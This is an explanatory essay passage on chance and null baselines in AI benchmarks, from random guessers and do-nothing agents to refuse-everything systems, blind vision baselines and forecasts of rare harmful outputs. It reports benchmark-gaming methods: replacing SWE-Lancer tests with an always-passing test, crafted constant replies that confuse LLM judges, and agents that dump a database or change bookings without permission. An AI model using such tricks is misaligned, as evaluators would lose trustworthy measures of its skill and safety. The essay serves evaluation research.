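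After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together. They also predicted that the risk would be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold improvement with AI, though nobody has tested this forecast. By comparison, ten years without an epidemic would shift the odds between annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% by only 13%.

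## Chance baselines in tests of AI models

Test scores for AI models need null baselines as much as forecasts do. The equivalent of Gilbert's "no tornado" rule depends on the test. On a multiple-choice test, it may be a program that picks options at random or always gives the most common answer. On other tests, it may be an agent that takes no action, a system that refuses every request, or a model that answers questions about a picture or passage without seeing it.

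### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

Random choice among *k* options is right 1/*k* of the time on average, but other guessing rules often do better on a particular test. Suppose the correct answers to 20 four-option questions are A four times, B seven times, C five times and D four times. Always answering B scores 35%. The scores from always answering A, B, C or D add up to 100%, so the best of these rules beats 25% unless each letter is correct equally often. Choosing B takes hindsight, as does fitting a constant forecast to the outcomes. A fair version would choose the letter using earlier questions.

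Researchers give a model a similar advantage when they try many prompts on the same questions and report the best score. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, propose comparing the best of *t* prompts with the best of *t* random guessers. If *F*(*j*) is the chance that one guesser gets at most *j* of the *n* questions right, the expected best score is

(1/*n*) × Σ [1 − *F*(*j*)^*t*], summed from *j* = 0 to *n* − 1

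On 20 four-option questions this gives:

| Random guessers | Expected score of the best one | Chance that at least one gets 9 or more right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4% |
| 10 | 40% | 34% |
| 200 | 53% | over 99.9% |

Getting 9 of the 20 right, or 45%, looks significantly better than chance if the researcher tried one prompt, but is unremarkable if that was the best score from ten prompts. The problem shrinks on longer tests. With 1,000 questions, the best score among ten guessers averages only about 27%.

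Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 prompts on each of 16 tasks with six small language models. Of the 255 best scores that beat ordinary chance, 56 did not beat the best score from as many random guessers as there were prompts. This baseline may be slightly too strict, because a model that makes similar guesses under every prompt gets fewer independent chances than 200 separate guessers do. If the researcher tests the chosen prompt on fresh questions, the right baseline is again ordinary chance, 1/*k*.

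### Agents that do nothing

Doing nothing is the correct response to some tasks. τ-bench tests AI agents as customer-service workers who can change a company's records. Some requests are ones the agent should turn down, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark passes the agent on these tasks if the records stay unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns empty responses therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An agent that prints the whole database passes a further 2% of airline tasks, because the benchmark only checks whether the reply contains the right text.

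An agent built on GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, below the 38% that an agent would score by doing nothing. The table adds later results from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which used 50 public airline tasks. The skill scores assume that doing nothing also passes 38% of these, or 19 tasks.

| Agent's model | Tasks passed | Skill score against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | +0.26 |
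| Claude Opus 4 | 44% | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | −0.05 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 30% | −0.13 |
| o3 (medium effort) | 20% | −0.29 |

Like Finley, an agent with a negative score may still have some skill. An agent that completes 12 of the 31 possible tasks and correctly turns down 3 of the 19 impossible ones scores 30%. It completes tasks that an idle agent can't, but it also changes bookings that it should leave alone. Reporting results for possible and impossible tasks separately would show both facts, and the second matters more to anyone worried about agents acting without permission.

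Reviewing only an agent's failures will not reveal this problem. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a check in which language models read the records of failed airline runs and decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. Because this check covers only failed runs, it misses an idle agent's undeserved passes, which running the idle agent reveals immediately.

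According to *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), the benchmark's developers have since released τ³-bench, which rewrote the customer's instructions or the expected actions in 29 of the 50 airline tasks but left the airline's written policies unchanged. Changing the expected actions can raise or lower the score an agent gets for doing nothing, so evaluators need to measure that score again on the new version instead of subtracting the old 38%.

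The same paper had independently identified seven tasks with ambiguous rules, and the release changed all seven. The release changed 29 tasks in total, or 58% of them. Seven tasks picked at random would all have been among those 29 with a probability of 1.6%, so the agreement is probably not due to chance, though it is weaker evidence than it would be if the release had changed fewer tasks.

Zhu and colleagues found related faults elsewhere. WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, accepted an empty reply to questions whose correct answer was "N/A". On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could replace the tests with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for developers includes reporting baseline comparisons, and none of the ten benchmarks they assessed met all of its reporting criteria.

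### Constant answers to automatic judges

Many benchmarks for open-ended questions use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0, for example, gives a model 805 instructions and asks the judge whether each reply is better than a reference model's. A null baseline for this test is a program that gives the same reply to every instruction.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that constant replies that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. The researchers then designed constant replies that confused the judge about which text it was supposed to assess.

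| Benchmark | Best crafted constant reply | Best verified real model, before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate, adjusted for length) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

An honest model's 57.5% is far above what plain constant replies score. But crafted constant replies can score high, so a high score does not prove that a model's answers are good if its developer had a reason to cheat. Neither rewording the judge's instructions nor filtering for unusual text reliably stopped the crafted replies from working.

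These rates depend on the judge. Without further tuning, the first crafted reply won 76.8% of comparisons with GPT-4 as the judge but less than 3% with two smaller judges from Meta. After Zheng and colleagues tuned it against those judges, it won about 95%. An evaluator who replaces the judge therefore has to test constant replies again, including crafted ones.

### Refusing everything

A system that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a safety test that contains only harmful requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. They also object that evaluators often treat refusal rates and similar metrics as measures of real harm.

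If the test includes harmless requests, a system that refuses everything fails those, but its score still depends on the mixture. With 80 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, it passes 80%. A better measure is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.80, while any system that ignores the content of the request scores 0 on average, however often it refuses. The same difference measures discrimination in probability forecasts.

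A model can also seem safe because it lacks the ability to do harm. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-2, a model from 2019, can't produce the weapon designs that a much more capable model might. Comparing a model's harmful output with that of a weak model helps distinguish good safeguards from lack of ability.

Refusal rates also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. For each kind, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model answers by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. The last column shows this product for Claude 3 Haiku, calculated from their figures.

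| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Answered, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

(The paper gives about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, but these figures don't follow from its formula.) The results differ by a factor of about 800, although all four refusal rates are above 80%. But the calculation doesn't measure how much harm an answer does, and a system that refuses everything gets the best possible result, zero in every row.

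### Withholding the image

A model can answer some questions about pictures from the wording alone. To find out how many, an evaluator runs the same model without the pictures. Suppose it scores 60% on a four-option test with the pictures and 40% without them. Its skill score is +0.47 against random guessing but +0.33 against the "blind" score. The second figure better measures how much the pictures improve the model's answers.

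MMStar is a benchmark of 1,500 four-option questions that its developers selected to make the image essential. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* reports a test of three models on it, with and without the images. On 303 questions, or 20.2%, as many models answered correctly without the image as with it. This doesn't by itself show that a fifth of the benchmark doesn't need its images.

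Chance would produce most of those ties. If a single model got 60% right with the image and 30% without it, and the two sets of results were unrelated, it would be right both times on 18% of questions and wrong both times on 28%, so the results would match on 46%. Chance produces fewer ties when the results of three models have to balance, but it still produces some. To estimate how many, the audit shuffled the blind results among the questions 999 times, keeping the three models' results together. On average, 17.0% of questions showed no gain after shuffling. Chance therefore accounts for 84% of the raw figure, leaving an excess of 3.2 percentage points, or about 48 questions.

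No shuffle matched the real figure, so the excess is statistically significant (p = 0.001). When any one model is dropped, the excess stays between 3.6 and 7.7 points, a narrower range than the raw figure's 25.5% to 34.4%.

Even the excess can't be read as a count of questions that a model can answer without the image, because part of it may come from difficult questions. The shuffle breaks every link between the runs with and without the image, including the link that exists because some questions are hard in both. All three models were wrong in both runs on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without the image on only 26.

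Across subjects, the excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6), and there was none in coarse perception. According to the audit, this is consistent with models using knowledge in place of the image, but mathematics and science questions may also be too hard for these models. Comparing the number of all-wrong questions in each subject would help distinguish the two explanations.

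Refusals further complicate the blind baseline. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of questions without the image, compared with 10.3% with it. Random guessing would get 25% of those unanswered questions right, so leaving them blank lowers the blind score and makes the image look more useful. Forcing every model to choose an option would give a fairer comparison.

The audit also looked for wrong answer keys by finding questions on which the models agreed on the same "wrong" option. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% after shuffling. The shuffled baseline is too low, because two models that are both wrong on a four-option question have only three options left and would agree a third of the time by choosing at random. The observed agreement is still well above a third, but it may come from shared mistakes rather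 than wrong answer keys, so a person has to check the 134 questions that the audit flagged.

On HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes/no questions, the excess was larger, at 5.4 points, and equally significant. But ranking the questions by how much the image helped did no better than chance at identifying those the benchmark's designers had labelled as image-dependent.

### Predicting test results

Running every model on every test is expensive, so some researchers try to predict the results. Lorenz and Fritz used panels of language models to estimate an agent's overall success rate. Entrants in a 2026 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS make more detailed predictions, estimating the probability that a particular AI system will get a particular question right. AIMS, a research lab at Stanford University, gives the rules in *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS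 2026* and set a deadline of 20 November 2026 for entries.

Entrants submit a program, which AIMS runs on benchmarks that it keeps secret. For each pairing of a system with a benchmark, the program makes predictions after receiving 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's results on other questions from that benchmark. The final score is a weighted average of the six Brier scores, in which the first and last count half as much as the others. AIMS supplies reference predictors that entrants can adapt, and the complete example in its instructions always predicts 50%, which scores 0.25.

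That is an easy baseline to beat, as one entry shows. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, report a score of 0.188, or 24.6% less error than answering 50%. Their program never reads the questions. After *s* successes in *n* revealed results, it predicts

(2*m* + *s*) / (2 + *n*)

where *m* is a starting estimate based on millions of public test results. If *m* is 50%, this is Laplace's rule of succession, the mechanical rule that Grilo applied to Metaculus questions.

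Ergun and colleagues compared the two versions on 79 public pairings. Laplace's rule scored 0.1996 and their fitted version 0.2003, so the public results didn't help on average. Before any results were revealed, the fitted estimate scored 0.253, slightly worse than answering 50%, so all of the program's advantage on these pairings came from counting the revealed results.

Laplace's rule can reach such scores even though it gives every question in a pairing the same probability, whether the question is easy or hard. If a system gets 80% of a benchmark right, the rule's expected score in the competition is 0.193. An entrant who claims to predict which questions a system will fail should therefore report the improvement over Laplace's rule, not over a forecast of 50%.

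For safety, the average success rate may matter less than rare failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 attempts will usually show no failures in 31 revealed results, or even in a much longer test.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Developers often test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to users who send millions. If the model does nothing dangerous in the test, a baseline like always forecasting "no tornado" predicts that it never will. After 1,000 requests without a dangerous response, Laplace's rule instead gives a 99% chance of at least one in the next 100,000. But it gives the same estimate whether the model refused firmly every time or nearly complied.

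*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, measures the probability that a model would produce a particular harmful output in response to each request, even if it usually refuses. Small probabilities add up over many requests, so if each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the output, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

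A small test will probably miss the most dangerous requests, which makes their risk hard to estimate. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls almost linearly at the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the score that only one request in 100,000 would reach. Their baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, which makes the negative logarithms of the probabilities log-normal. This informed baseline depends mostly on ordinary requests rather than the most dangerous ones.

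The main tests concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability for any single request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
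| Share of requests above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |

The new method's forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the baseline. That is a large improvement, but a factor of 20 is still the difference between a 2% risk and a 40% one. The new method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

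The choice of measure affects how impressive these results look. In the tests of the highest probability, both methods had average absolute errors below 0.02, presumably because most of the true probabilities were tiny. Always forecasting zero might have done about as well on that measure, but its error in powers of ten would have been infinite.

Another useful comparison would be a no-change forecast, which would predict that the most dangerous request after release will be as dangerous as the most dangerous one in the test. With 1,000 test requests and 90,000 later ones of the same kind, this forecast would be too low about 99% of the time, because the most dangerous of all 91,000 is nearly always among the later ones.

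The method's advantage was smaller in some other tests. When Jones and colleagues forecast how strongly a model would favour options such as seeking power, averaged over random sets of multiple-choice questions, the two methods had similar errors. The researchers also used the forecasts to choose which of two models would be better at finding dangerous requests on a fixed budget. The choice was right in 63% of 223 cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better and 50% for a coin toss. Many of the cases differed only in the budget or the assumed cost, so they provide less evidence than 223 independent cases. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two models differed by a factor of more than 100, but that figure should be compared with a separate majority-choice baseline, because one model may have been better in most of those cases.

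Jones and colleagues made forecasts from a sample of requests and tested them on at most about a thousand times as many. They also assumed that people would make the same kinds of request after release as in the test. Attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and neither the fitted line nor the log-normal baseline accounts for that.
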